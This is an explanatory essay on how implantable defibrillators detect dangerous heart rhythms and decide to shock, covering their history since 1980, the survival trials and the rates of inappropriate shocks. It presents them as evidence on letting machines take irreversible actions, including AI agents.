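# Implantable defibrillators as evidence on letting machines take irreversible actions

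## How an implanted defibrillator decides to shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device in the body that detects dangerous fast heart rhythms and treats them by pacing or by an electric shock. Its generator, a sealed case under the skin or muscle of the chest, holds a battery, capacitors and a computer. Its lead, an insulated wire that runs through a vein into the heart, senses the heartbeat and carries the shock. People have lived with ICDs since 1980, and the devices have always delivered shocks without needing approval from the patient or a doctor. Few machines have been allowed to take irreversible actions on people without case-by-case approval for so long, so the record of ICDs is useful evidence for deciding how much to delegate to machines today, including AI agents.

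Doctors call an ICD secondary prevention if the patient has already survived a deadly heart rhythm, and primary prevention if the patient has a weak heart but has never had such a rhythm. *Evaluation of arrhythmia detection and discrimination efficacy of modern cardioverter defibrillators* (Gausz, 2025) gives the usual European criterion for primary prevention: heart failure with symptoms, and a main chamber that pumps out 35% or less of its blood with each beat even after three months of the best drug treatment. Nobody knows whether a primary-prevention patient will ever have a dangerous rhythm, or which one it would be, so doctors have to base the device's settings on what happened to other people.

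### The rhythms, and the time available

In a normal heartbeat, an electrical signal starts in the upper chambers, the atria, and spreads to the main pumping chambers below, the ventricles. Ventricular fibrillation (VF) is chaotic electrical activity in the ventricles. The muscle quivers, blood stops moving, and the person loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes unless something stops the fibrillation. Ventricular tachycardia (VT) is a fast, regular rhythm that starts in the ventricles. It may stop by itself, the patient may tolerate it, or it may turn into VF. According to *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* (Zanker, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), most patients with VT do not faint at once.

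A supraventricular rhythm is a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles, such as atrial fibrillation or sinus tachycardia (the fast pulse of someone running). These rhythms seldom need a shock, but they can drive the ventricles as fast as some VTs do. Most of the complexity in an ICD's software exists because of this overlap in rates.

A shock stimulates all the heart's muscle cells at once, after which the normal rhythm can take over again, according to Immanuel Herzzentrum's *Cardioverter defibrillators (ICD or AICD)*. Shocks work best when given early. In the Netherlands, Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, analysed 3,723 people without ICDs who collapsed in front of a witness and whose first recorded rhythm was ventricular fibrillation (VF). Among those shocked within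 six minutes of the emergency call, 70% left hospital alive, compared with 33% of those who waited ten minutes or more. Each extra minute was associated with a 6% lower chance of survival in relative terms, and the first shock became less likely to end the VF.

Most of those patients received chest compressions before the ambulance came, which slows the decline. *Hands-On Defibrillation Skills of Pediatric Acute Care Providers* repeats the commonly quoted figure of a 7–10% fall per minute for people who get no resuscitation.

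Given these numbers, an ICD cannot wait for permission to shock. The patient is unconscious, and a remote doctor would have to receive the tracing, read it and answer within minutes, at any hour. But the device does have time to observe more heartbeats before it acts. If the Dutch slope holds in the first minute, ten extra seconds of watching would lower the patient's chance of survival by about one percent. The study could not measure delay that finely, since its clock usually started at the phone call.

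### One episode from first beat to shock

Suppose a patient with a single-lead defibrillator is sitting in a chair when the ventricular rate jumps to 200 beats per minute (bpm). Devices differ between manufacturers, so this example mostly follows Biotronik, whose staff describe its method in unusual detail in *Tachycardia detection in modern implantable cardioverter–defibrillators* (Brüggemann, Dahlke and colleagues, 2016).

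**Sensing.** The lead picks up a sharp electrical spike each time the ventricles contract. The device resets its threshold for detecting spikes after each beat, because the size of the signal changes with the rhythm and VF can produce very small ones. If a spike measures 16 millivolts (mV), the device ignores all signals for 110 milliseconds (ms), then accepts only those above 8 mV until 350 ms have passed, then those above 4 mV for another 156 ms. After that, the threshold falls by an eighth every 156 ms until it reaches a floor, 0.8 mV by default, or a new beat arrives.

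The threshold starts high so that the device doesn't count the T-wave, a smaller wave that follows each spike as the muscle recovers. A device that counts both reads 100 bpm as 200. But at a true 200 bpm the beats come every 300 ms, so the threshold never falls below half the height of the last spike, and the device can miss a small beat after a large one. Doctors can switch on a setting that raises the early threshold to 75% of the spike to suppress T-waves, or one that cuts the holding period from 350 to 110 ms to catch faint VF. Each makes the opposite mistake more likely, and Brüggemann and colleagues advise retesting VF detection after either change.

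**Counting intervals by rate zone.** The device measures the interval between successive spikes and sorts it into a rate zone, a band of heart rates with its own treatment rules. Our patient's 300 ms intervals fall into a VT zone, where a counter goes up by one for each short interval and down by one for each long one. The VF zone, which covers the fastest rates, instead requires a certain number of recent intervals to be short, for example 30 of the last 40, so the device can miss a few beats in an uneven signal and still detect VF. At this step, the device counts any rhythm that is fast enough as VF, even if it is actually a different rhythm.

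**Detection time.** The device acts only if the rhythm lasts, which gives a VT that would stop by itself time to do so. In 2015, a panel of the international heart-rhythm societies recommended that primary-prevention devices wait 6 to 12 seconds or 30 intervals, and that the slowest rate they treat be between 185 and 200 bpm (Healio, 2016). The panel gave both recommendations its highest grade. The evidence came largely from trials of longer waits and higher rate thresholds, especially MADIT-RIT.

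Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2019), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, translated the advice into settings for each manufacturer's devices. The table lists the settings for patients with no history of VT. The times in seconds are calculated for a rhythm at the slowest rate in its zone, with no missed beats. Where the rule counts intervals, a faster rhythm reaches the required count sooner.

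| Maker | Fastest zone | Time before treatment | Slower treated zone | Time before treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | from 240 or 250 bpm | 30 intervals (about 7 s) | from 187 bpm | 30 intervals (9.6 s) |
| Biotronik | from 231 bpm | 30 of 40 intervals (7.8 s) | from 188 bpm | 30 intervals (9.6 s) |
| Boston Scientific, long wait | from 250 bpm | 8 of 10 intervals, then 5 s (6.9 s) | from 185 bpm | 8 of 10 intervals, then 12 s (14.6 s) |
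| Boston Scientific, high rate | from 200 bpm | 8 of 10 intervals, then 2.5 s (4.9 s) | none | |
| Medtronic | from 188 bpm | 30 of 40 intervals (9.6 s) | none | |

With the Biotronik settings, our patient's device reaches its count after 9 seconds. A Boston Scientific device on the long-wait setting would take more than 14 seconds given the same heartbeats.

**Discriminators.** A discriminator is a rule that withholds treatment when the signal looks like a supraventricular rhythm. Three use the ventricular signal alone:

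- Onset: VT tends to start abruptly, while an exercising heart speeds up gradually. The usual test is a jump of 20% in rate.
- Stability: VT is regular and atrial fibrillation is not. The device compares each interval with the three before it and typically allows a difference of 40 ms or 12%.
- Shape: a supraventricular beat travels down the normal wiring and looks like the patient's ordinary beat. Biotronik's version withholds treatment if fewer than half the fast beats look abnormal.

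A second lead, in the atrium, lets the device compare atrial and ventricular rates more directly. If the ventricles beat faster than the atria, the rhythm is VT. If the atria are faster and the ventricles irregular, it is probably atrial fibrillation, and Biotronik's algorithm subtracts four from the VT counter for each such beat. Rhythms in which both beat at the same rate are harder to classify, and for these the algorithm uses regularity, onset and the timing between chambers. Brüggemann and colleagues, all Biotronik employees, cite clinical studies in which the two-chamber algorithm recognised every VT and 89% of supraventricular rhythms, so even by the maker's figures it failed to recognise about one supraventricular rhythm in nine.

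The rules favour treatment. Zanker and colleagues describe Boston Scientific's design concept as treating any rhythm above the rate limit unless a discriminator indicates that treatment should be withheld. The company also offers a timer that overrides a decision to withhold treatment if the fast rhythm goes on too long, though Stiles and colleagues recommend leaving it off in the devices where they mention it. Above about 230 bpm, the recommended settings use only rate and duration, without discriminators.

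Our patient's beats have an abnormal shape, so the device begins treatment with antitachycardia pacing, which is painless. It delivers a short burst of pacing slightly faster than the VT, typically eight pulses at 88% of the VT interval. For this patient, that means one pulse every 264 ms for about two seconds. A well-timed burst can break the circuit that sustains the rhythm. In the VF zone there is usually time for only one burst, just before or during charging, and Biotronik's devices give it only if the rhythm is regular. *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia*, a case report, cites a 69% success rate for pacing VTs in that zone with intervals longer than 240 ms.

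If the burst of pacing doesn't stop the fast rhythm, the device counts fast beats again and the battery starts to charge the capacitors. Charging to full energy takes very roughly ten seconds, and longer as the battery runs down. One maker's devices deliver a 42-joule shock.

Once an implanted defibrillator starts charging, a setting determines whether it can still cancel the shock. It delivers a committed shock even if the heart's rhythm recovers during charging, but cancels a non-committed shock in that case. Biotronik's devices keep classifying beats while they charge, stop if three out of four are slow, and let the stored energy drain into a resistor, which can take up to ten minutes.

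After an implanted defibrillator cancels one shock, it always delivers the next, even if the heart appears to have recovered, because the apparent recovery may be ventricular fibrillation that the lead has stopped detecting. Without this rule, a device with intermittent sensing could keep cancelling shocks until the patient died.

If the VT is still present when charging ends, the device waits for the next fast beat and fires 30 ms after it. For a committed shock, the device also tries to synchronize with a beat, but if it finds none, it still fires within two seconds. Our patient gets the shock between 20 and 30 seconds after the VT began. The device then resumes counting the intervals between beats. If 12 of 16 are slow, the episode is over and every treatment is available again. Otherwise, the device charges for another shock. Boston Scientific advertises up to eight shocks in the VF zone.

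### Three errors and where they arise

An inappropriate shock is a shock for something other than VT or VF. Unnecessary therapy is treatment of a real VT that would have stopped by itself. Missed therapy is when VT or VF needs treatment but gets it too late or not at all. The first two are easy to confuse because they feel the same to the patient, but they come from different steps and call for different remedies. *Sensing and detection in Medtronic implantable cardioverter defibrillators* (Brown and Swerdlow, 2016) attributes the vast majority of needless shocks to three causes: oversensing (counting signals that are not ventricular beats), supraventricular rhythms classified as VT, and VT that would have stopped by itself.

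Oversensing is a failure at the first step, where the device counts extra signals such as T-waves or electrical noise from a broken lead. *T-Wave Oversensing with Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Strik, Ploux and colleagues, 2023) notes that the frequency of T-wave oversensing seems to differ between manufacturers. Later steps don't reliably catch oversensing because they all use the corrupted count. Misclassifying a supraventricular rhythm is a failure of the rate zone and then of the discriminator. Unnecessary therapy comes from too short a detection time, and the fix is to wait longer.

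The last check can also fail, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict from the settings. The case report *Inappropriate ICD Shocks* describes a patient with atrial fibrillation whose device had begun to charge. The device had to count five intervals as normal rhythm to cancel the shock. But the doctors had also programmed a monitoring zone, a band of slower rates that the device was supposed only to record, and beats in that band did not count as normal. The device therefore counted only four normal intervals and delivered a shock that a requirement of three would have prevented.

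Errors at nearly every step can also cause missed therapy. At the first step, the device may undersense, failing to count beats that occur. *Cardiac arrhythmia spot light* describes a Boston Scientific generator that failed to sense VF, although a Medtronic generator connected to the same lead in the same patient detected it. VT may also run below the slowest treated rate, or a discriminator may mistake it for a supraventricular rhythm. Stiles and colleagues warn that in Abbott's devices, a VT whose rate hovers at the border between two zones can split its beats between two counters and take twice as long to detect. Mitchell (2025), in *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators (ICD)*, also lists hardware causes, including a shifted lead and a flat battery.

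Almost any adjustment that reduces one kind of error increases another. The right balance depends on how much worse a missed treatment is than a needless one, which can be expressed as a formula, and MADIT-RIT tested the balance itself. However, the evidence that reaches doctors is skewed. Stiles and colleagues point out that patients who avoid an unnecessary treatment never learn of it, whereas the device records a missed one in detail. Case reports will therefore make long waits look more dangerous than they are, so the panel gave more weight to randomised trials and large registries than to anecdotes.

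### In what sense the action is irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it afterwards. Most of what an ICD does before the shock is reversible, because a counter can be reset and a charged capacitor can be drained. The shock itself cannot be undone, since the patient has already felt it.

A patient usually survives a wrong shock with the heart beating as before, though the shock is painful and frightening and sometimes causes lasting distress. But in catecholaminergic polymorphic ventricular tachycardia, an inherited disease in which stress hormones trigger VT, the pain and fear of a shock can set off a storm of further arrhythmias and shocks. *Catecholaminergic Polymorphic Ventricular Tachycardia*, a review of the disease, calls such a storm potentially lethal. A correct shock can set one off as easily as a wrong one.

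Withholding a shock leaves the device able to fire later, but during VF that option lasts only minutes. A missed shock is then usually fatal, although a bystander with a public defibrillator may still save the patient. A missed VT may stop on its own. Both shocking and failing to shock can therefore be irreversible, and failing to shock generally has the worse outcome. This is why ICD makers design the device to favour a shock in doubtful cases. It also reverses the usual picture of a dangerous machine, in which switching it off is safe.

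### Who decides, and when

People make every decision about a shock months or years before it happens. The manufacturer makes the most basic ones. Neither doctor nor patient can change the 135 ms for which a Boston Scientific device ignores the ventricle after each beat, or Biotronik's 12-of-16 rule for the end of an episode. Some filters and holding periods in Biotronik's devices can be adjusted, but only with help from an experienced company employee.

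The doctor who programs the device chooses the zones, the detection time, the discriminators, the pacing and whether shocks are committed. Factory settings matter because a busy clinic may leave them unchanged. Medtronic's factory settings already match the detection settings in the table, but those of Abbott, Biotronik and Boston Scientific do not. A doctor also can't copy numbers from one make to another because, as Zanker and colleagues caution, similar names refer to different calculations. Stiles and colleagues had to approximate settings tested in one company's devices on another's, and they acknowledge that nobody had formally tested the results.

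The patient decides whether to have an ICD, and Stiles and colleagues want doctor and patient to decide on the settings together. In practice, few patients can say whether 30 intervals is better than 24, but they can say how they would weigh a needless shock against a missed one, and the settings reflect that judgement. After the implant, their consent stands until they withdraw it, either by asking a doctor to switch the shocks off or, for a short while, with a magnet held over the chest.

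## The first implant in 1980 and the dispute over building it

Michel Mirowski, a Polish-born cardiologist, began thinking about an automatic defibrillator because of the death of Harry Heller, his former chief at a hospital in Israel. Heller had been having bouts of VT. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Mirowski Legacy*, he did not want to stay in hospital indefinitely, attached to an external defibrillator, and soon died of VF. Mirowski wanted a machine that would let such a patient go home, so it had to work without a doctor present.

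He moved to Sinai Hospital in Baltimore in 1968 and started work the next year with a colleague, Morton Mower. Their first design measured blood pressure inside the right ventricle. If it found no pressure for six seconds, it charged a capacitor and delivered a shock. Pressure is arguably the better measure, since a fast rhythm kills only if blood stops moving. But the sensor proved unreliable, and the team switched to measuring electrical signals. Standard ICDs still infer from those signals whether the patient is in danger, and can be wrong.

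A large pacemaker company backed the project in 1970 and left after two years because it saw no market, according to *The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a history in the BC Medical Journal. Stephen Heilman, a physician and engineer who owned a small company called Medrad, then lent Mirowski its engineers. By 1975 the team had a version that fitted inside a dog, and it stopped 17 of 18 episodes of VF in five anaesthetised dogs. They also filmed a dog collapsing and getting up again. Some cardiologists who saw the film accused Mirowski of training the dog, and believed the film only when the team added the heart tracing.

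On 4 February 1980, at Johns Hopkins Hospital, the surgeon Levi Watkins implanted the device in a 57-year-old woman who had survived repeated VF. The team then put her into VF on purpose. American Kahani reports that nothing happened for 15 seconds as she lost consciousness, and that the implant fired while the doctors were preparing an external defibrillator. The delay was probably normal, since the version tested in dogs had needed 15 to 20 seconds.

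### Lown and Axelrod's objections

Bernard Lown had introduced the direct-current external defibrillator in 1962, so his opinion carried great weight. Lown and Axelrod (1972) called the implant "an imperfect solution in search of a plausible and practical application" in *Implanted standby defibrillators*, an editorial in *Circulation*. They doubted that it would work and that many people would need it if it did.

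The critics were wrong about the shock itself. Lown did not believe that the pulse from a discharging capacitor, which worked through the chest wall, would suit a heart shocked from inside. But in 1971 and 1972 Mirowski's group tried it on 11 patients during bypass surgery, and shocks of 5 to 15 joules ended ventricular fibrillation in nine of them. Lown also feared damage to the heart muscle. King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues (1985) reviewed the early evidence in *The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation of the automatic implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*. Six dogs that received a total of 200 defibrillation attempts had no visible injury, and neither did eight patients whose hearts pathologists examined after death. This rules out gross damage, but eight autopsies cannot exclude a subtler effect on an already weak heart.

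The editorial's doubts about sensing and reliability were better founded. Lown questioned whether a machine could recognise VF, and whether one that had sat idle for months would work when needed. Machines can recognise VF, but telling it apart from everything else that produces fast signals is still the main difficulty in ICD software. Some leads and generators did later fail when needed, and patients died.

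Lown also objected on ethical grounds that testing whether the device senses VF requires causing VF in a living patient. Mirowski's team ran such tests, and they became a normal part of the operation. The risk was easier to defend in patients who had already had several cardiac arrests, with a surgical team standing by, than it would be in someone who had never had one.

The remaining objections concerned the need for the device. *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8* quotes the claim that the "very rare patient" with frequent VF belonged in a coronary care unit, on effective drugs. Lown and Axelrod added that no precise method existed for identifying the people at risk, so doctors would burden a large group to save a few. Arthur Moss, a cardiologist in Rochester, New York, wrote to the journal in Mirowski's defence and later led the trials that refuted the claim about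 drugs. Lown and Axelrod were right about prediction, and doctors still cannot say which patients will need the device, but they came to think the burden on the large group was worth accepting.

### What the first device could do

The first model, the AID (automatic implantable defibrillator), recognised VF by the shape of the electrical signal. In a normal rhythm the signal is flat between beats, so it spends most of its time near the baseline, but in VF it is almost never flat. The device tracked how much time the signal spent near the baseline and began charging when that time was too short. This method works well for VF, but a VT can have clear flat stretches between its beats, and the AID was not designed to treat VT.

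The device's first shock delivered 25 joules. If that failed, the device could fire three more times, at up to 30 joules. After the fourth shock, it could not treat again until the patient had gone 35 seconds without fibrillation, so it gave no further help to a patient whose fibrillation continued.

Nobody could change the device's settings, and all its shocks were committed. It kept no tracing of the rhythm that triggered each shock. An external recorder could save the 20 seconds before a shock and the minute after, but only if the patient happened to be connected to it. Doctors soon asked for a shock counter and a way to switch the device off from outside the body.

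The AID weighed 280 grams according to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, or 225 grams according to the BC Medical Journal. Surgeons had to open the chest to attach one electrode to the heart, and they put the generator in the abdomen. The entry criteria were therefore strict. King-Rankine and colleagues report that the first patients had to have survived at least two cardiac arrests outside an acute heart attack, and to have had VT or VF documented despite drug treatment. By 1984, one arrhythmia episode was enough if drugs had failed and doctors could provoke the rhythm again in the laboratory.

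### What later models corrected

The AID-B, introduced in 1982, added a lead that counted the heart rate, which let it treat VT as well as VF. It fired only if the rhythm was both fast and abnormal in shape. It also timed the shock to a heartbeat, because a shock at the wrong point in the heart's cycle can make a VT faster or turn it into VF.

King-Rankine and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who needed more than 20 shocks to his heart on one day in April 1984, delivered through a wire connected to a bedside machine. He received an AID-B the next month, and within six months it had ended nine spontaneous episodes of VT. During a test he felt something strike him in the chest, which he found painful but tolerable.

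Counting the rate also forced the doctor to guess in advance how fast the patient's VT would be and how fast the pulse would go during exercise, because the manufacturer built each AID-B to order with a fixed rate limit. Correcting a bad guess meant replacing the generator. In 1988, the Ventak-P let doctors reprogram the rate limit and the shock energy after the operation.

In the early 1990s, manufacturers added antitachycardia pacing, because many ventricular tachycardias that the older devices shocked would have stopped after a painless burst of pacing. Around the same time, they changed the shock so that its polarity reverses partway through. This cut the energy needed to stop ventricular fibrillation by more than 30% and left a larger margin against a failed shock.

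Defibrillators that could cancel a shock spared patients a needless one if their ventricular tachycardia ended while the device was charging. Many of these patients were awake. But the ability to cancel also created a new way for the device to fail to deliver a shock that was needed.

Stored recordings of the heart's signal helped doctors correct their own errors about why a device had fired. Before these recordings, a doctor had little more to go on than the patient's description and a count of shocks. A patient who was awake when the device fired might have had VT, atrial fibrillation or a broken lead, each of which calls for a different remedy. Once devices saved the signal from the seconds before a shock, doctors could see what the device had reacted to and change its settings. Reliable figures on how often ICDs shock wrongly depend on these recordings, so there is little reliable evidence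 on this from the first decade of use.

The operation also became smaller. From 1988, surgeons could pass the whole lead system through a vein instead of opening the chest. *Development of the Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, a historical review, credits these leads with turning the ICD into a device for primary prevention. A smaller operation makes it much easier to justify an implant that someone may never need.

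### The trials that justified the device

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the ICD for routine use in 1985, after about 400 implants and without a large randomised trial. The case for approval relied on comparing patients' outcomes with what doctors thought would have happened without the device. Among the first 52 patients, 23% died within a year, compared with an expected 48%. The expected figure was too high if it counted every rhythm the device shocked as fatal, because some episodes of ventricular tachycardia would have stopped on their own. By 1990, about 12,000 people had received a device.

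Controlled trials followed. AVID (1997) randomly assigned people who had survived VF or a dangerous VT to an ICD or to antiarrhythmic drugs, mostly amiodarone. This directly tested Lown's preferred treatment, and the ICD group had fewer deaths. Smaller trials in Canada and Hamburg also found fewer deaths with ICDs, although neither was conclusive alone.

Giving the device to people who had never had such a rhythm was a bigger step. The first MADIT trial (1996) was cautious, enrolling 196 heart-attack survivors in whom doctors could provoke a dangerous rhythm that drugs did not suppress. MADIT-II, reported in *Prophylactic Implantation of a Defibrillator in Patients with Myocardial Infarction* (Moss 2002), dropped that test and required only an earlier heart attack and a main chamber that pumped out 30% or less of its blood per beat. Seventy-six hospitals took part, and three patients received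 a device for every two who did not (Zepf 2002).

SCD-HeFT (2005) compared an ICD, amiodarone and a placebo in patients with heart failure from any cause whose left ventricle pumped out 35% or less of its blood with each beat. The ICD was deliberately simple, with one lead and no antitachycardia pacing. DANISH (2016) also tested ICDs, but in patients whose heart failure did not come from blocked coronary arteries and who had much better background treatment than those in SCD-HeFT.

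| Trial | Patients in the comparison | Follow-up | Deaths with ICD | Deaths without ICD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | 1,016 | 18 months | 80 of 507 (15.8%) | 122 of 509 (24.0%) | 8.2 points |
| MADIT-II | 1,232 | 20 months | 105 of 742 (14.2%) | 97 of 490 (19.8%) | 5.6 points |
| SCD-HeFT, ICD against placebo | 1,676 | 46 months | 182 of 829 (22.0%) | 244 of 847 (28.8%) | 6.9 points |
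| DANISH | 1,116 | 68 months | 120 of 556 (21.6%) | 131 of 560 (23.4%) | 1.8 points |

These are deaths from any cause, which is the right measure here because it includes patients killed by the operation, by a missed VF or by a shock that made things worse. The first three results therefore show that the device saved more people than it killed. They don't show that its decisions were usually right, because a count of deaths leaves out painful mistakes that patients survive. Both MADIT-II and SCD-HeFT recorded many inappropriate shocks.

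Amiodarone did no better than placebo in SCD-HeFT, which is more evidence against the drug programme that Lown and Axelrod recommended.

The absolute differences also show how many people carry the device for each life saved. In MADIT-II, doctors implanted about 18 ICDs to prevent one death over 20 months. In SCD-HeFT, the device prevented death in roughly one in 14 patients over five years, but 31% of the ICD group received at least one shock. Sensible Medicine's *PROFID EHRA*, an opinion piece, therefore goes too far in claiming that about 13 of 14 primary-prevention patients never receive a shock.

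The DANISH result is compatible with anything from about a third fewer deaths to an eighth more. Among patients with an ICD, 24 died suddenly, compared with 46 without one, but the ICD group had only 11 fewer deaths overall. One possible reason is that some of the people the ICD rescued soon died of something else. Age also seemed to matter, since patients under 68 did live longer with the device. More than half of the patients in both groups also had a pacemaker function that coordinates the two ventricles and itself prolongs life, so the trial is weaker evidence about patients who lack one.

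An earlier trial, DINAMIT, found no survival gain from ICDs among 674 patients who joined within 40 days of a heart attack. Fewer patients in the ICD group died of arrhythmia, but more died of other causes, so a device can do its delegated task well without helping the patient.

### The benefit under modern drugs

An ICD extends life only by preventing deaths from arrhythmia, so anything else that prevents those deaths reduces its benefit. Sensible Medicine cites an analysis of about 40,000 patients without ICDs in heart-failure trials, which found that sudden deaths fell 44% between the oldest and newest trials. Those trials ended in 2014, before some of today's standard drugs came into wide use.

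The long follow-up of DANISH fits this pattern. The American College of Cardiology's *DANISH Extended Follow-Up* (2025) reports that the ICD still reduced sudden cardiac death by 46%. Harlan Krumholz, who edits the journal that published the results, commented that patients die of other causes over time.

The strongest recent challenge concerns heart-attack survivors, the group in which MADIT-II had found a benefit. *Mortality reduction with implanted defibrillator for primary prevention of sudden death* (Sepehri Shamloo, Chiba and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths with and without an ICD among 32,214 survivors with badly weakened hearts. The survival advantage with an ICD shrank steadily between 1995 and 2014, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Defibrillatoren nach Herzinfarkt* (2026). The researchers could no longer detect an advantage in the data from 2015 to 2020, according to the German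 press release *Plötzlicher Herztod* (idw, 2026).

Nobody assigned these patients at random, so the result could reflect who got a device rather than the device's effect. But doctors tend not to implant ICDs in people they expect to die soon, which should make the device look better than it is, so finding no benefit is a fairly bad sign. The same bias weakens the main evidence on the other side, a comparison of 2,247 European patients in which 5.6% a year died with an ICD and 9.2% without. The gap remained after adjustment for known differences between the groups, but adjustment can't remove unrecorded differences.

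Better selection of patients might restore the benefit, but attempts have gone poorly. The same research project pooled records from more than 140,000 heart-attack survivors and, idw reports, could not reliably predict an individual's risk of sudden death. Two trials looked for candidates among people with milder heart damage. The European Society of Cardiology, ESC (2025), reported that REFINE-ICD found no survival gain for heart-attack survivors with warning signs in their heart tracings. CMR GUIDE selected patients by scarring on a heart scan and also found no overall improvement in its main outcome, though ESC (2026) adds that younger patients appeared to benefit. HCPLive (2026) notes that a substantial share of sudden cardiac deaths occur in people whose hearts pump too well to qualify for a device under current guidelines, and that doctors have no validated tool for identifying those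 at risk.

None of this applies directly to secondary prevention. People who have already survived VF have a much higher risk of another episode, and the case for giving them an ICD is still strong.

PROFID EHRA, a randomised non-inferiority trial of primary prevention after a heart attack, is testing whether patients on modern drugs alone do acceptably as well as those on the same drugs plus an ICD. Dagres, Gale and colleagues, in *Prevention of sudden cardiac death after myocardial infarction by defibrillator implantation*, justify the trial on the grounds that the original trials are more than 20 years old. The investigators plan to enrol about 3,595 patients at 180 hospitals in 13 countries and to count deaths from any cause, according to DAIC (2023). TrialX's *Prevention Of Sudden Cardiac Death After Myocardial Infarction by Defibrillator Implantation*, a copy of the trial's registry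 entry, still listed it as recruiting in mid-2026. European guidelines continue to give the implant their strongest recommendation for these patients.

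## How often devices shock wrongly, and what harm it does

Researchers counted the inappropriate shocks in the survival trials by reviewing the heart signals that the devices had stored. *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks in MADIT II* (Daubert, Zareba and colleagues, 2008) reports that 83 of 719 patients (11.5%) in that trial received at least one inappropriate shock. *Prognostic Importance of Defibrillator Shocks in Patients with Heart Failure* (Poole, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) reports that 141 of 811 patients (17.4%) in SCD-HeFT did, and that 61 of those 141 were shocked inappropriately more than once.

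Devices in SCD-HeFT treated any rhythm of 188 bpm or more once 18 of 24 intervals between heartbeats were short enough, which takes about six seconds. The settings now recommended for the same manufacturer keep that rate but require 30 of 40 intervals, so the old figures come from a device that starts treatment sooner than the one a patient should get today.

The largest recent count comes from Medtronic's own database. Curtis, Auricchio and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Benefit*, followed 237,627 US patients who received a first ICD between 2013 and 2024. According to the American College of Cardiology's *How Many ICD Patients Receive Appropriate Shock Therapy By 10 Years?*, 4% had received an inappropriate shock after one year and 19% after ten years. The figures for a first appropriate shock were 8% and 33%. Over ten years, patients were a little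 more than half as likely to receive an inappropriate shock as an appropriate one.

*Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* (Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much lower figure among 2,998 people who received a device at one Copenhagen hospital between 2010 and 2020.

| Patients | Follow-up | At least one inappropriate shock | At least one appropriate shock |
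|---|---|---|---|
| MADIT-II, 719 | about 21 months | 11.5% | 23.5%, counting pacing |
| SCD-HeFT, 811 | 45.5 months (median) | 17.4% | 22.4% |
| Copenhagen, 2,998 | 4.3 years (median) | 2.7% | 12.1% |
| US Medtronic database, 237,627 | 1 year | 4% | 8% |
| US Medtronic database, 237,627 | 10 years | 19% | 33% |

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The rate of inappropriate shocks in MADIT-II depends on what is counted. In the trial, 11.5% of patients had an inappropriate shock, or 13.9% if inappropriate pacing is included. Of all shock episodes, 31.2% were inappropriate, because some patients had many inappropriate episodes, including one who had 16.

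Length of follow-up also matters, because the share of patients with at least one inappropriate shock can only grow. Dividing by time gives about 6.6% of patients a year for MADIT-II, 4.6% for SCD-HeFT and 1.9% for the ten-year US data, but this only partly corrects the problem because the risk changes over time. In the US data, 4% of patients had their first inappropriate shock in the first year, and fewer than 2% a year did after that. One likely reason is that doctors correct the settings after a first mistake. In Copenhagen, they reprogrammed the device after 15 of 26 first inappropriate shocks, and only eight patients in the whole cohort had a second.

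Studies also define inappropriate shocks differently. Poole and colleagues included shocks delivered after a VT had already stopped by itself, whereas the Danish definition covers only shocks for supraventricular rhythms, oversensing and noise. Neither definition can identify a VT that would have stopped a few seconds later without a shock. Both therefore count shocks for such VTs as appropriate, so the right-hand column of the table is not a count of lives saved.

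The studies also differed in who decided whether a shock was appropriate. In SCD-HeFT, two reviewers independently read every available recording. Curtis and colleagues had three experts read 595 randomly chosen episodes and used a statistical model to classify the rest, which is reasonable for so large a database but makes the result an estimate. The paper's authors included Medtronic employees. In Copenhagen, clinic staff entered shocks in a national registry. Frodi and colleagues warn that some shocks may never have been entered, so the Danish figure is probably too low. Nearly half of the Danish patients had already survived a dangerous rhythm, compared with a fifth of the American patients. The Danish patients should therefore have had more appropriate shocks, but the registry shows fewer.

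A comparison within one cohort avoids most of these problems. Among Danish patients who got their device up to 2015, about one in 36 received an inappropriate shock over roughly four years, compared with about one in 86 among later patients. Appropriate shocks also fell, from one in eight to one in 15. Longer waits and higher rate thresholds probably explain part of the drop in inappropriate shocks, but Frodi and colleagues had no data on the settings, and better drugs for heart failure would also reduce both kinds of shock. In the US data, only people who received their device in 2013 or 2014 could have been followed for ten years. Those implants predate the 2015 recommendations, so someone who gets an ICD now may well have a risk below 19%.

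### What deceives the device

Atrial fibrillation is the most common cause of inappropriate shocks in adults, and it set off 44% of them in MADIT-II. In the ALTITUDE project, seven specialists reviewed the first shock of 3,809 patients on Boston Scientific's remote-monitoring network (Powell, Saxon and colleagues, *Survival after shock therapy in implantable cardioverter-defibrillator and cardiac resynchronization therapy-defibrillator recipients*, 2013). Of these first shocks, 41.3% were inappropriate. Atrial fibrillation caused 18% of all first shocks, or 44% of the inappropriate ones (American College of Cardiology, *Survival After Shock Therapy in ICD and CRT-D Recipients*, 2014).

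In atrial fibrillation the atria send a stream of irregular impulses towards the ventricles, and the tissue between them lets only some through. If it lets through enough, the ventricular rate passes the device's limit. The irregular rhythm should then show that the cause is atrial fibrillation, but the intervals between beats vary less when the heart is fast. The stability discriminator, which checks for this irregularity, also works only if a doctor has switched it on. In MADIT-II it was on in 17% of the patients who received inappropriate shocks and in 36% of those who did not.

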